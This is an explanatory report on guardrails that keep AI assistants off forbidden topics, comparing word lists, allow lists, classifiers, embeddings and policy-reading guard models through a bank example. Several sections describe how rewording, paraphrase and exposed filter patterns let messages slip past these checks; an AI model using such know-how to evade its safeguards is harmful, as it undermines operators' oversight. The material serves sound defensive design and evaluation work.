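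Keywords that name a subject often miss requests for help because people don't use those words when they ask. Boomi, which makes software for connecting business systems, gives "lawsuit" and "legal advice" as sample filter words in *Configuring guardrails*. A tenant who writes "My landlord gave me an eviction notice. Should I leave or fight it?" uses neither. Rahbar and colleagues' matcher had 3,658 phrases for 173 topics, about 21 per topic, and still missed more than a third of the relevant remarks.

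### Exceptions to a block list

The "gold card" entry is an allow list in the narrowest sense, a set of exceptions to a block list. Discord accepts up to 100 exceptions for an operator's own keyword rule and up to 1,000 for a rule based on Discord's ready-made lists. LiteLLM lets operators put exceptions in the same file as a category's keywords.

An exception should specify how much of a message it exempts. For example, a customer might write, "I have your gold card. Should I put my bonus into gold?" If "gold card" exempts the whole message, the request for advice gets through, but if it exempts only those two words, the later "gold" still triggers the block list. An operator can exempt only the phrase by removing it from a copy of the message and running the block list on that copy. Stream limits its exceptions to certain checks, so a link to a website the operator has approved no longer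 counts as unknown or forbidden, but the message can still trip a check for scams or harassment.

In some products, an allow list instead limits which messages can pass. According to Kong's documentation, a message passes if it matches no pattern on the deny list (Kong's name for a block list) and, where an allow list exists, at least one pattern on it. A message that matches both lists is blocked.

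Suppose the bank moves its rules to Kong and adds "gold card" to the allow list, expecting this to make an exception to the deny list's entry for "gold". Messages that mention the gold card still contain "gold", so the deny list blocks them. Kong also blocks every other message because it doesn't match the allow list, so the assistant no longer answers anybody.

Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway with a similar feature, tests the allow list first. According to Apache's *ai-prompt-guard*, a message that passes the allow list must still avoid every deny pattern, so the documentation is misleading when it says the allow pattern takes precedence. The two gateways therefore pass the same messages, and the order of the tests can change only which error a rejected message produces.

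### When several rules fire

Several block rules can match one message and call for different actions. For example, a bank might want to mask card numbers but block questions about gold, and a customer's message might contain both. LiteLLM checks its keyword categories before its patterns for things like card numbers. Each keyword in a category also has a severity of low, medium or high, and the operator sets the minimum severity that triggers an action. The default minimum is medium, so low-severity keywords have no effect unless the operator lowers it.

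Word lists often run alongside a classifier, and products combine the two differently. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that the service checks a message against all configured policies in parallel. If the guardrail intervenes, the user gets a preset "blocked" message. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety can instead stop as soon as a list entry matches and skip the classifier. That saves a little time, but the operator doesn't get the classifier's result, which could have shown whether the entry was a good one.

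### Closed lists of topics and answers

An allow list can also define everything the assistant may discuss. In the IT help desk example in Kong's *Allow and deny*, the allow patterns include "what is", "how do I", "install" and "reset", and the deny patterns include "hack" and "malware".

Those allow patterns would handle the bank's four messages better than the bank's own block list, but only by luck. They would reject the questions about gold and savings, which contain none of the permitted expressions, and accept the question about the card's fee because it begins with "What is". Their only mistake would be to reject the question about the word "bond". The patterns test how a customer phrases a question and have nothing to do with banking, so they would also wrongly accept "What is the best place for my savings?" and wrongly reject "I've lost my card".

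A useful closed list would name subjects, such as card fees, lost cards and opening hours. Some vendors offer this as a separate check. Infor's *Custom guardrail types* lists "Restrict To Topic" alongside an ordinary ban list, and OpenAI's guardrail toolkit has an off-topic check meant to keep responses within the business's scope. Such checks usually need a model that can recognise a subject however the customer words it.

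Literal closed lists also give odd results in long conversations. Apache's feature can optionally join all the messages in a chat and check them as one text. With this option on, one early "what is" would satisfy the allow list for the rest of the chat, and one mention of gold would block everything the customer wrote afterwards.

The most restrictive option is a closed list of approved answers. Google Cloud's *Guardrails* includes an outcome called "Say exactly", which gives the user a fixed reply when a rule fires. A bank could write such replies for its 50 most common questions and limit the assistant to them. Every reply would then be approved, but some might not fit the question. For example, if a rule gives the amount of the fee whenever it detects "annual fee" and "gold card", a customer who asks how to avoid paying the fee would be told only how much it is.

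### Two defaults and their errors

A block list allows everything it doesn't mention, while a closed list refuses everything it doesn't mention. Here are invented results for each list on the same mix of 10,000 messages as before, 100 of which ask for investment advice.

| | Block list | Closed list of topics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests for advice let through, out of 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Harmless messages stopped, out of 9,900 | 99 | 990 |

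The closed list in this example covers 90% of harmless questions, which would be respectable, but it still turns away 990 customers. Because most messages are harmless, each percentage point of missing coverage leaves another 99 customers without an answer. The block list turns away far fewer customers but lets through eight times as many requests for advice.

The bank will also notice wrongful refusals more easily than requests its block list misses. Customers complain when an assistant refuses to discuss a lost card, and the refusals appear in the logs. A request for advice that the block list misses looks like any other conversation, and the customer may be delighted with the answer, so the bank will find it only by reading messages that its guardrail let through.

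The choice between an allow list and a block list depends largely on whether permitted or forbidden messages are easier to describe. An assistant that only activates cards has perhaps a dozen legitimate subjects, so an allow list is practical. A general banking assistant has thousands, and its customers will keep thinking of new ones. A block list causes less trouble in that case, as long as the bank can tolerate the forbidden messages it misses or has another check to catch them.

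### What current products offer

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, includes a word filter. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, the filter accepts up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each, so it can include "invest in gold" but not "should I buy gold". As with denied topics, the bank can set each entry to block a match or only report it, with separate settings for messages and answers. It could therefore block "guaranteed return" in answers while letting customers ask whether a return is guaranteed.

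AWS describes the matching only as exact. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a personal blog with study notes on AWS's products, adds that it matches whole words and ignores case. If so, "invest" would catch "Invest" but not "investing", and the bank would have to list each form. This is worth testing, which takes a minute, because a filter that also matched parts of words would block customers who ask the bank to investigate a charge.

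Microsoft offers block lists in two services. Azure AI Content Safety allows 10,000 terms across all lists, and each term can have up to 128 characters. According to Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*, a list in Azure OpenAI can hold 10,000 entries, each either an exact term or a regular expression of up to 1,000 characters. If an answer matches an entry, the service cuts it off at that point, so the customer may already have read the beginning.

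| Product | How entries match | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bedrock word filter | Exact words and phrases | 10,000 entries, three words each |
| Microsoft, Azure AI Content Safety | Listed terms | 10,000 entries in total, 128 characters each |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Exact terms or regular expressions | 10,000 entries per list, 1,000 characters each |
| Google Cloud | Whole words, any mention or regular expressions | None stated |
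| Boomi | Listed words and phrases | 100 entries, 50 characters each |
| LiteLLM | Whole words, phrases as substrings, or regular expressions | None stated |

LiteLLM also has ready-made keyword categories for medical, legal and financial advice, although keywords are a poor way to distinguish advice from information. LiteLLM recommends the keyword filter for cases that don't need a machine learning model.

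Vendors still add literal filters to new products. In August 2026, OutSystems' *New agent guardrail policies* announced word and phrase filters along with denied topics.

### What literal rules do well

Keyword filters are faster than language models and can cost less. Rahbar and colleagues timed 200 decisions, each on whether one remark matched one topic. The median time for regular expressions rounded to 0 milliseconds. Two models that compare embeddings took 6 and 29 milliseconds, and four of Google's Gemini language models took between 346 and 5,580. The language models also cost between 1 cent and $5.38 per 1,000 decisions. For AWS's European cloud, *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists word filters as free and denied topics at about €0.26 per 1,000 blocks of text of up to 1,000 characters.

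A word list runs faster than a classifier, but it shortens the customer's wait only if it replaces the classifier or lets the system skip it. If the two run in parallel, the customer still waits for the slower one. The time saved matters most on live phone calls, where the software may have to check each remark against hundreds of topics.

Literal rules are also more predictable than classifiers. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails and advises customers to keep testing, so a message near the edge of a denied topic could get a different result next month. But AWS also continually updates its profanity list, and a bank that turns it on doesn't control which words are on it.

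Many products also record which rule was triggered. Microsoft's service returns the name of the list and the entry that matched. AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord* documents a record of the matched word and the action taken. Kong can include the matching pattern in the error it returns, but advises against showing this to outsiders, who could use it to work out the rules. A bank can use such a record to explain to a regulator or customer why the assistant refused to answer, but not to show that the refusal was right.

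An operator can change a list without training a model, and Microsoft reports that an edit usually takes effect within five minutes. If a newspaper reports problems with a fund, a bank can stop its assistant from discussing that fund the same morning. Operators can also rewrite a denied topic quickly, but the effect of adding a word to a list is easier to predict.

Updates can fail without an obvious error, though. If LiteLLM rejects the location of a category file, the category runs with no rules, and the operator has to read the startup log to find out. A bank should therefore send a test message after every change.

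Literal rules work best on strings with a fixed form. The name of a fund, competitor or internal project usually has few variants. Account numbers vary but share a format, so one regular expression can match them all. LiteLLM has ready-made patterns for US Social Security numbers and the main types of payment card, and it can replace a match with a label before the message reaches the main model. For these jobs, a classifier that works by meaning would be slower and probably less reliable, because a number has hardly any meaning.

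Even a pattern can match text it wasn't meant to catch. LiteLLM's documentation gives an example pattern for employee numbers made up of three capital letters, a hyphen and four digits. A customer who asks for the "MAY-2026" statement would also trigger it.

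## How does a system recognise a topic by its meaning?

The message "My savings lose value every year. Where would you put them?" gets past a word list because none of its words is typical of requests for investment advice. For a guardrail that works by meaning, the operator can define investment advice with thousands of labelled messages, a few sample phrases, a short description or a full written policy. Methods that rely more on a language model's general knowledge need fewer examples but give the operator less control over the result.

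### Trained intent classifiers

An intent classifier assigns each message to one of a fixed set of intents, such as "report a lost card" or "ask for investment advice". To build one, a bank collects messages and has people label them. A training program then adjusts the classifier until its labels mostly match the human ones. Many classifiers start from BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns text into numbers that reflect how each word is used, and a final layer converts those numbers into a score for each intent. The classifier picks the intent with the highest score.

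IBM's guardrail system includes a classifier of this kind for health advice. As DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *OneShield*, it labels text as health advice, health text that isn't advice, or general content. On a public test set, about 13% of the texts it flagged as advice were not advice, and it missed about 11% of the texts that were.

The label for health text that isn't advice matters because such text uses the same vocabulary as health advice. *Backprompting* (2025) notes that detectors for legal and financial advice face the same problem. The bank would need plenty of harmless examples like "What does the word bond mean?", or its classifier might learn to treat any financial term as a sign of advice. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier isn't given the policy behind the labels and has to infer it from the examples.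 If the labellers applied the policy inconsistently, the classifier will learn their mistakes too.

Vendors can do much of the work of building a classifier. Microsoft, for example, offers custom categories in Azure AI Content Safety. The customer writes a definition of up to 1,000 characters and uploads at least 50 examples that fit it, and preferably some that don't. A language model generates more examples from these, and the service trains a classifier on the enlarged set. The table of limits lists only English and a maximum of three categories per user. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the feature is still in preview, and training takes about five to ten hours.

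The French AI company Mistral sells a pre-trained classifier. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* lists health, financial and law categories, each covering content that contains or seeks "detailed or tailored" advice. Like Llama Guard's category for specialised advice, these categories cover some answers that aren't tailored to anyone. The classifier scores each category from 0 to 1, and customers can set their own thresholds.

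A trained classifier can only output labels it saw in training. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) trained a classifier on one app's intents, where it scored 96.8%, and then tested it on another app with different intents, where it inevitably scored 0%. A language model given the relevant list of labels in its prompt scored about 94% on both apps without retraining.

A system can also fail to recognise that a message fits none of its labels. In the same paper's test on a public set of customer requests, Anthropic's Claude recognised 85.6% of the requests that belonged to no listed intent, while a trained classifier recognised 58.1%. A bank that uses a trained classifier needs an "other" label and varied examples for it, because customers will ask about things nobody thought to include.

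### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that represents a text. The model that produces it is trained to give texts of similar meaning similar lists. A guardrail can embed a customer's message and a sample phrase for a topic, then measure how similar the two lists are. The operator doesn't have to train anything and needs only a few sample phrases.

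The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are treated as arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the arrow, √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²). The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in a list doesn't change the result, because it depends only on the arrows' directions.

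Suppose an embedding had just three numbers that measured how much a text concerns investing, how much it concerns cards and how strongly its writer asks for a recommendation. This table uses invented values to compare the bank's four messages with the sample phrase "Should I invest in gold?"

| Message | Investing | Cards | Recommendation | Similarity to sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Should I invest in gold?" | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
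| "My savings lose value every year. Where would you put them?" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.93 |
| "What does the word bond mean?" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| "What is the annual fee on your gold card?" | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.36 |

The savings question scores (3 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 4 × 2) / (5 × 3) = 14/15, or 0.93. If the bank stops every message that scores 0.7 or more, it gets all four right. A threshold of 0.5 would also stop the bond question, and a threshold of 0.95 would let the savings question through.

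The individual numbers in a real embedding have no such labels, and nobody chooses what each one measures. Rahbar and colleagues concluded from their customer service calls that cosine similarity depended more on shared wording than on a shared topic. A real embedding model might therefore give the card question a higher score than the savings question, because it shares the word "gold" with the sample phrase. In the researchers' tests, embeddings worked better when the system compared a remark with each of a topic's key phrases and kept the highest score than when it compared the remark with a single description of the topic.

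### A railway assistant with a threshold of 0.3

The same measure can keep an assistant within a subject. Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, built an assistant that answers engineers' questions about three technical specifications, one of them 701 pages long. The system retrieves the passages that seem most relevant to each question, usually three, and gives them to the main model.

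The guardrail calculates the cosine similarity between the question and each passage, then averages the results. If the average is below 0.3, the engineer gets a default message instead of an answer. A question with similarities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25 would pass, because they average 0.35. A question about football might score 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and would be rejected because the average is 0.10. A second check compares the model's answer with the same passages and rejects the answer if the average similarity is below 0.5.

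This works as an allow list, with the documents defining the permitted subject, so nobody has to list football, cookery and everything else the assistant shouldn't discuss. But a low average can also mean that the system retrieved the wrong passages. Averaging can also block a question that the documents do answer. If one passage answers the question and scores 0.6 while the other two score 0.1, the average is 0.27 and the engineer gets no answer.

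In the first round of tests, users reported seeing the default message when it wasn't needed. After the team changed the retrieval method and the system prompt, testers noticed an improvement in the next round. The value of 0.3 came from the team's own tests. A bank shouldn't simply copy it, because another embedding model could give quite different scores for the same texts.

A check like this would also do little to stop investment advice at a bank whose documents include fund brochures, because "Should I invest in gold?" could be very close in meaning to a brochure about a gold fund.

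### NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, combines embeddings with a language model. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), the paper that introduced it, describes it as a proxy between the user and the main model. Developers write rules in a language called Colang. They define each intent, which NVIDIA calls a canonical form, with example phrases, and write flows that set out what should follow it.

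The bank's rule could look like this in the first version of Colang:

```
define user ask for investment advice
  "Should I invest in gold?"
  "Is now a good time to buy shares?"
  "What should I do with my bonus?"
```

define user ask about card fees
  "How much does the gold card cost?"
  "Do you charge a yearly fee?"

define user ask what a term means
  "What is a dividend?"
  "What does APR stand for?"

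define bot offer adviser
  "I can't recommend investments, but an adviser can help."

define flow investment advice
  user ask for investment advice
  bot offer adviser
```

NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* explains what happens when a customer sends the savings question:

1. The toolkit embeds the message and retrieves the five nearest example phrases. Here they would probably include the one about the bonus.
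2. It puts those phrases and their intents into a prompt, along with general instructions, a sample conversation and the current conversation, and asks a language model to name the customer's intent.
3. If the model answers "ask for investment advice", the bank's flow applies and the customer gets the reply about an adviser.
4. If no flow fits the intent, the toolkit retrieves the five most relevant flows and asks the model to choose the next step. Unless the developer has written a reply for that step, the model writes one.

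The embeddings only select the examples, and the language model makes the decision. This should help with the savings question, since the model can recognise a request for a recommendation even if the nearest phrase is worded differently. The examples still matter, because if all five concerned fees and definitions, the model would have little basis for using the bank's label.

NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* explains that the model can also label a question with an intent the developer hasn't defined. It could label the savings question "ask about savings", which matches no flow. The investment flow would then be among the suggestions for the next step, and the model might still offer an adviser, but it could equally answer the question.

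In NVIDIA's tutorial, a greeting that matches a flow with a prepared reply needs one model call and takes 0.48 seconds. A question about the capital of France matches no flow, so it needs three calls and takes 1.79 seconds. The bank's refusals would therefore be quicker than its answers to ordinary questions. The toolkit can optionally combine the three calls into one.

In Colang's second version, developers have to turn on matching by meaning. An example flow in NVIDIA's *Dialog Rails* responds only to the exact messages "hi" and "hello", as a word list would, until the developer activates a component called "llm continuation". After that, "hello there!" also matches, and messages that match nothing go to the model.

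### Short topic descriptions

An operator can also describe a topic and ask a model whether a message fits the description. Rahbar and colleagues used a simple prompt that gave the model a description such as "The customer is asking to be refunded or to get their money back", followed by the customer's remark, and told it to reply only YES or NO. The language models did better with descriptions than with lists of key phrases, while embeddings did better with key phrases.

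The researchers counted the few replies that were neither YES nor NO as no match. In their application, this only meant that a staff member didn't see a coaching card. In a guardrail, the same rule would let the message through, so the operator needs to decide in advance what should happen when a check fails. Mistral has a setting that blocks the request if its moderation service fails.

Amazon Bedrock offers this method as a feature called denied topics. The bank can define up to 30 topics, each with up to five sample phrases. The classic tier limits each definition to 200 characters and handles English, French and Spanish. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes a standard tier that allows 1,000 characters and many more languages. Customers who choose the standard tier must let AWS process requests in other regions, so the bank may need to check whether its rules on customer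 data allow this.

AWS says the definition should only describe the subject. "Block all contents associated to cryptocurrency" is wrong because it is an instruction. Examples belong in the separate field for sample phrases.

### Exceptions and allow lists

AWS also forbids negative definitions, such as "All contents except medical information". Its guidance doesn't explain this rule in detail, but it describes a topic as a theme or subject, and "everything except medicine" isn't one. The only subject in the definition is medicine, so a classifier that looks for text related to the definition could flag the medical questions the operator wanted to allow.

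The rule also applies to small exceptions. The bank can't define its topic as "questions about investments, except requests for definitions". It has to describe the topic narrowly enough to leave definitions out, for example as "requests for a recommendation about where to put money".

Bedrock's topic setting can't serve as an allow list. It accepts only the type "DENY", so the bank can't list card fees, lost cards and opening hours and have everything else blocked. The bank could define 30 unwanted topics, but customers would soon ask about one it hadn't defined.

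Other tools do accept a list of permitted topics. Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, has a guardrail with fields for valid and invalid topics. According to Drupal's *Restrict to Topic Guardrail*, a language model identifies which listed topics appear in a message. If the operator has filled in the valid list, the message must match at least one topic on it and none on the invalid list. The example configuration, for a shop, permits shipping, returns, billing and "general inquiries", and forbids financial advice. "General inquiries" is risky because a model could reasonably put almost anything under it.

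The software then matches the model's answer to the list. In the default mode, the two must be identical, so if the list contains "banana" and the model returns "banana fruit", the software doesn't count it as a match. A "semantic" mode tells the model to copy entries exactly, but accepts small differences if the strings are at least 75% similar. Despite its name, this mode compares spelling. By the standard formula of the PHP function it uses, "banana fruit" and "banana" are only 67% similar, so Drupal's own example would fail at the default threshold of 75%.

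*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* describes classifiers that take the permitted scope from the assistant's system prompt instead. They receive the system prompt and the user's message, and score from 0 to 1 how likely the message is to be off-topic. One version embeds the two texts separately before comparing them, while the other reads them together. A bank could use such a classifier without listing any topics, as long as its system prompt made the scope clear.

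### The four messages again

Suppose the bank uses the definition "requests for a recommendation about where to put money", with "Should I invest in gold?" as a sample phrase. The last column shows the expected results if the model applies the definition as a careful person would.

| Message | Word list | Topic description |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I invest in gold?" | Stopped, correctly | Stopped, correctly |
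| "My savings lose value every year. Where would you put them?" | Let through, wrongly | Stopped, correctly |
| "What is the annual fee on your gold card?" | Stopped, wrongly | Let through, correctly |
| "What does the word bond mean?" | Stopped, wrongly | Let through, correctly |

A model using the description should classify all four messages correctly. It can recognise "Where would you put them?" as a request for a recommendation about money, and "gold" in the third message as a description of a card.

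Other questions are less clear. "Is a fixed-rate savings account better than an instant-access one?" asks for a recommendation about where to put money, but the bank probably wants its assistant to help customers choose an account. The topic description is too broad here, and a better model wouldn't necessarily help, because it would apply the same description. The bank would have to specify investments in the description, which might make the system less likely to catch the savings question.

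### Guard models that read a written policy

A longer policy can include such distinctions. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) divides guard models into those with built-in categories, such as the original Llama Guard, and newer ones that follow a policy given in the prompt. The newer group includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. It takes a policy and the text to classify, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a decision. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and examples close to the boundary. A shortened version for the bank might read:

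```
INSTRUCTIONS
Return 1 if the message asks for investment advice.
Return 0 if it does not.

DEFINITIONS
Investment: an asset held to earn a return, such as
shares, bonds, funds or gold.

VIOLATES (1)
- Asks which investment to buy, sell, hold or choose
- Asks where to put money so that it grows or keeps its value

SAFE (0)
- Asks what a financial term means
- Asks about the cost of the bank's cards
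- Asks which of the bank's savings accounts suits a need

EXAMPLES
"Is now a good time to buy shares?" = 1
"Which savings account lets me withdraw at any time?" = 0
```

The "safe" section contains the kind of exceptions that Bedrock's definitions must leave out. The bank could also turn the policy into an allow list by defining its permitted subjects as safe and everything else as a violation.

The guide advises against using vague words such as "usually" in policies and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. It recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, roughly 300 to 450 words, although the model can handle about 10,000 tokens. One prompt can include several policies, but this slightly reduces accuracy.

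General-purpose models can do the same job. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a medical assistant whose prompt forbids individualised medical advice. Its developers didn't think this instruction was enough, since a worried patient may press for a diagnosis and a helpful model may supply one. They added a second check that screens each reply, using a prompt with a detailed definition of individualised advice and many examples. They tuned this second prompt on conversations labelled by medical students.

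Shieldstral, released in August 2026, expects the policy as a yes-or-no question. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that each request contains instructions, the question and the text to judge. The bank could ask, "Does this message ask for a recommendation about investments?" The model calculates a raw score for "yes", *y*, and one for "no", *n*, and the software combines them:

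score = e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*)

If *y* is 2 and *n* is 0, the score is 0.88. The bank can set a threshold on this score, as it can with cosine similarity. It can't do this with a written verdict, which has no score (*Iris Content Guard*).

Mistral trained Shieldstral partly on pairs of similar policies, with texts written to break one policy but not the other. This should help it separate advice from information, although it would still have to be tested on the bank's own messages. Shieldstral answers one question per request, so a policy with many parts needs more calls. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) made ten calls to Shieldstral for each social media post, one for each type of harm in the policy.

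The same paper also rewrote Llama Guard 4's categories to match that policy. But Meta trained the model on the original categories, so it may follow the new ones less closely than a model trained to work with many policies would.

### What it costs to read for meaning

All these methods run a model on each message they check. An embedding model or a small classifier adds little delay, while a guard model that writes out its reasoning can add a lot. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) offers a choice between a quick verdict and a reasoned one. *Iris Content Guard* avoids both the policy prompt and the written verdict by learning its policy during training. It therefore takes less computing power to run, but it must be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches.

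Results are also less predictable than with a word list. Drupal labels its topic guardrail "non-deterministic", meaning the same message can get different results. Mistral warns that when it updates its classifier, customers who rely on the scores may have to adjust their thresholds.

The decisions are harder to explain, too. An embedding check can record the nearest sample phrase and the similarity, but not a reason a customer would find meaningful. gpt-oss-safeguard can output the rule it applied and a short rationale, which is more useful to a reviewer. However, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) lists "hallucinated chains of thought" among the safety challenges it examined, so the bank shouldn't treat the rationale as a reliable record of how the model decided.

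Operators can reduce computation by screening messages with a small classifier first. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find messages about subjects such as biology and self-harm, and sends only those to its reasoning model. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) sends a message to a language model only if a small classifier is uncertain about it. The language model then selects one of the classifier's most likely intents, or none if none fits.

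The first check has to catch nearly everything relevant, because the second check only runs on the messages the first one flags. If the bank used its word list as the first check, it would still miss the savings question.

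## How often does rewording a question defeat the check?

Rewording a question defeats a word list much more often than it defeats a good language model. Rahbar and colleagues tested both on real customer calls and found that keyword patterns missed 37.5% of the remarks they should have caught, while the best language model missed 17%. Some guard models do far worse than that on professional jargon or in languages other than English.

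Most customers who reword a question aren't trying to evade anything. The invented messages below are all requests for investment advice, and none contains "invest", "gold" or "bond", the three entries on the bank's block list.

| Variation | Message |
|---|---|
| Synonym | "Should I buy bullion?" |
| Indirect question | "My savings lose value every year. Where would you put them?" |
| Slang | "Ten grand burning a hole in my pocket. What's a decent punt?" |
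| Speech error | "Should I buy guilts?" (the customer said "gilts", British government bonds) |
| Another language | "¿Debería invertir en oro?" |
| Jargon | "Is this a good time to add duration?" (to buy bonds that repay later) |

A language model trained on some Spanish and financial text has a fair chance of interpreting all six correctly, although it might misinterpret "guilts". People also reword messages on purpose to get past a guardrail, and a check that fails on ordinary wording is unlikely to stop them.

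### Customer calls

Rahbar and colleagues at Dialpad, a call software company, paired remarks from 11 companies' calls with 173 topics. Three annotators labelled each pair as a match, no match or ambiguous. The researchers set aside 73 pairs with no clear answer. Of the remaining 2,655, about 24% were matches.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median time | 95% of decisions within | Price per 1,000 |
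|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword patterns | 0.850 | 0.625 | 0.721 | 0 ms | 0 ms | No fee |
| Embeddings (all-MiniLM-L6-v2) | 0.689 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 6 ms | 7 ms | No fee |
| Embeddings (e5-base-v2) | 0.673 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 29 ms | 32 ms | No fee |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.887 | 0.786 | 0.833 | 346 ms | 528 ms | $0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.931 | 0.703 | 0.801 | 461 ms | 771 ms | $0.033 |
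| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.818 | 5,580 ms | 8,365 ms | $5.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.847 | 1,742 ms | 5,018 ms | $0.55 |

The table shows each method in the format that suited it, with key phrases for embeddings and descriptions for Gemini models. The prices are Google's fees and exclude the cost of running servers.

Embeddings caught more rewordings than the keyword patterns, but their F1 was no higher because they raised many more false alarms. For every 1,000 relevant remarks, the patterns would catch 625 and raise about 110 false alarms. The first embedding model would catch 731 and raise about 330. Gemini 3 Flash would catch 829 and raise about 128, which is 204 more remarks caught than with the patterns and about 18 more false alarms.

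This advantage depends on the description. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same key phrases that the patterns used, its recall was 0.603, slightly below the patterns' recall. A bank that pastes its old word list into a prompt may therefore gain very little.

Paying more didn't reliably help either. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost over 500 times as much as Flash-Lite and had a lower F1. Gemini 3 Flash did best, but one decision in 20 took more than five seconds, a delay customers would notice if the assistant had to wait for the check. Flash-Lite looks like the better choice for a live guardrail, since its F1 was only 0.014 lower than Gemini 3 Flash's and it took about a fifth of the time.

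Dialpad's speech recognition, which produced the transcripts, has a word error rate of 14.26%, or roughly one wrong, missing or extra word for every seven spoken. The typical remark had about ten words, so it would contain one or two errors on average. About 11% of remarks repeated a word immediately ("my, my vehicle"), and 24% contained a filler such as "uh" or "you know". The researchers didn't repeat the test on clean transcripts of the same remarks, so it's unclear how many misses came from speech errors and how many from synonyms. Typed messages would avoid misheard words, but they contain typos.

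The labelling may have helped the language models a little, because annotators judged each remark against the same topic description that the Gemini models read, while the patterns had only the key phrases. The annotators also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement score was 0.66 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of the "errors" in the table are probably reasonable readings of a vague remark.

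The study covers English call-centre topics, and telling a refund request from a change of address is easier than telling investment advice from information. Dialpad has not released the transcripts because they contain customers' private details, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The study is still the most useful evidence here for a company choosing between a word list and a classifier, because it uses real customers' wording.

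### Hints

Some customers imply the question without asking it. A customer who writes "My brother-in-law says gold. He's usually wrong" is talking about a relative, but probably wants to know whether the bank agrees with him about gold.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested how language models handle such hints when they judge Korean customer support conversations against a rule. In 36 cases, the client mentioned the circumstances for an exception only indirectly. Depending on the model, between 43% and 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. The rate was about 90% for the small GPT-5.4 nano and about 50% for two Gemini models. Thirty-six cases are too few to rank the models with much confidence, but the range is wide enough that a bank should include hints in its own test messages.

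### Paraphrases

A guard model may also change its verdict when a text's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models that score an assistant's answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both sentences are refusals, but the second counts as unsafe because its score is below the threshold of 0.5.

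For the main test, the researchers took prompts from a hate speech dataset, generated answers and had a small language model paraphrase each answer. They grouped the original answers by score. The table gives the percentage of answers in each group for which at least one paraphrase received the opposite verdict. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

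| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0.25 or less) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Ambiguous answers start near the threshold, so a small change in score can flip the verdict. An answer confidently rated unsafe needs a much larger change to flip, and Pinneri and Louizos take such flips as a sign that guards respond to surface wording. Formal language seems to be partly responsible. Llama Guard gave 0.26 to a statement that people with mental disabilities should be shut away from society, and 0.87 to a paraphrase that "recommended" separating them for their own protection.

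The rates overstate the effect of any single rewording, because an answer counts if even one of its several paraphrases flips the result. The percentages for unsafe answers also look like fractions of small groups (35.7% is 5 out of 14, for example), so a few answers could change them a lot. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which lets authorised people in, and the score rose from 0.21 to 0.90.

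The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked them. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. A stricter confidence setting raises that figure.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to be more consistent. They computed one target score for each set of paraphrases and adjusted the guard so that every paraphrase scored closer to it. This method needs no human labels. Using the average score as the target made guards very consistent, partly by pushing every score towards "safe", but accuracy on a separate safety test fell. A target that depends on how the scores are spread worked better. For instance, if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, so those few don't pull it up.

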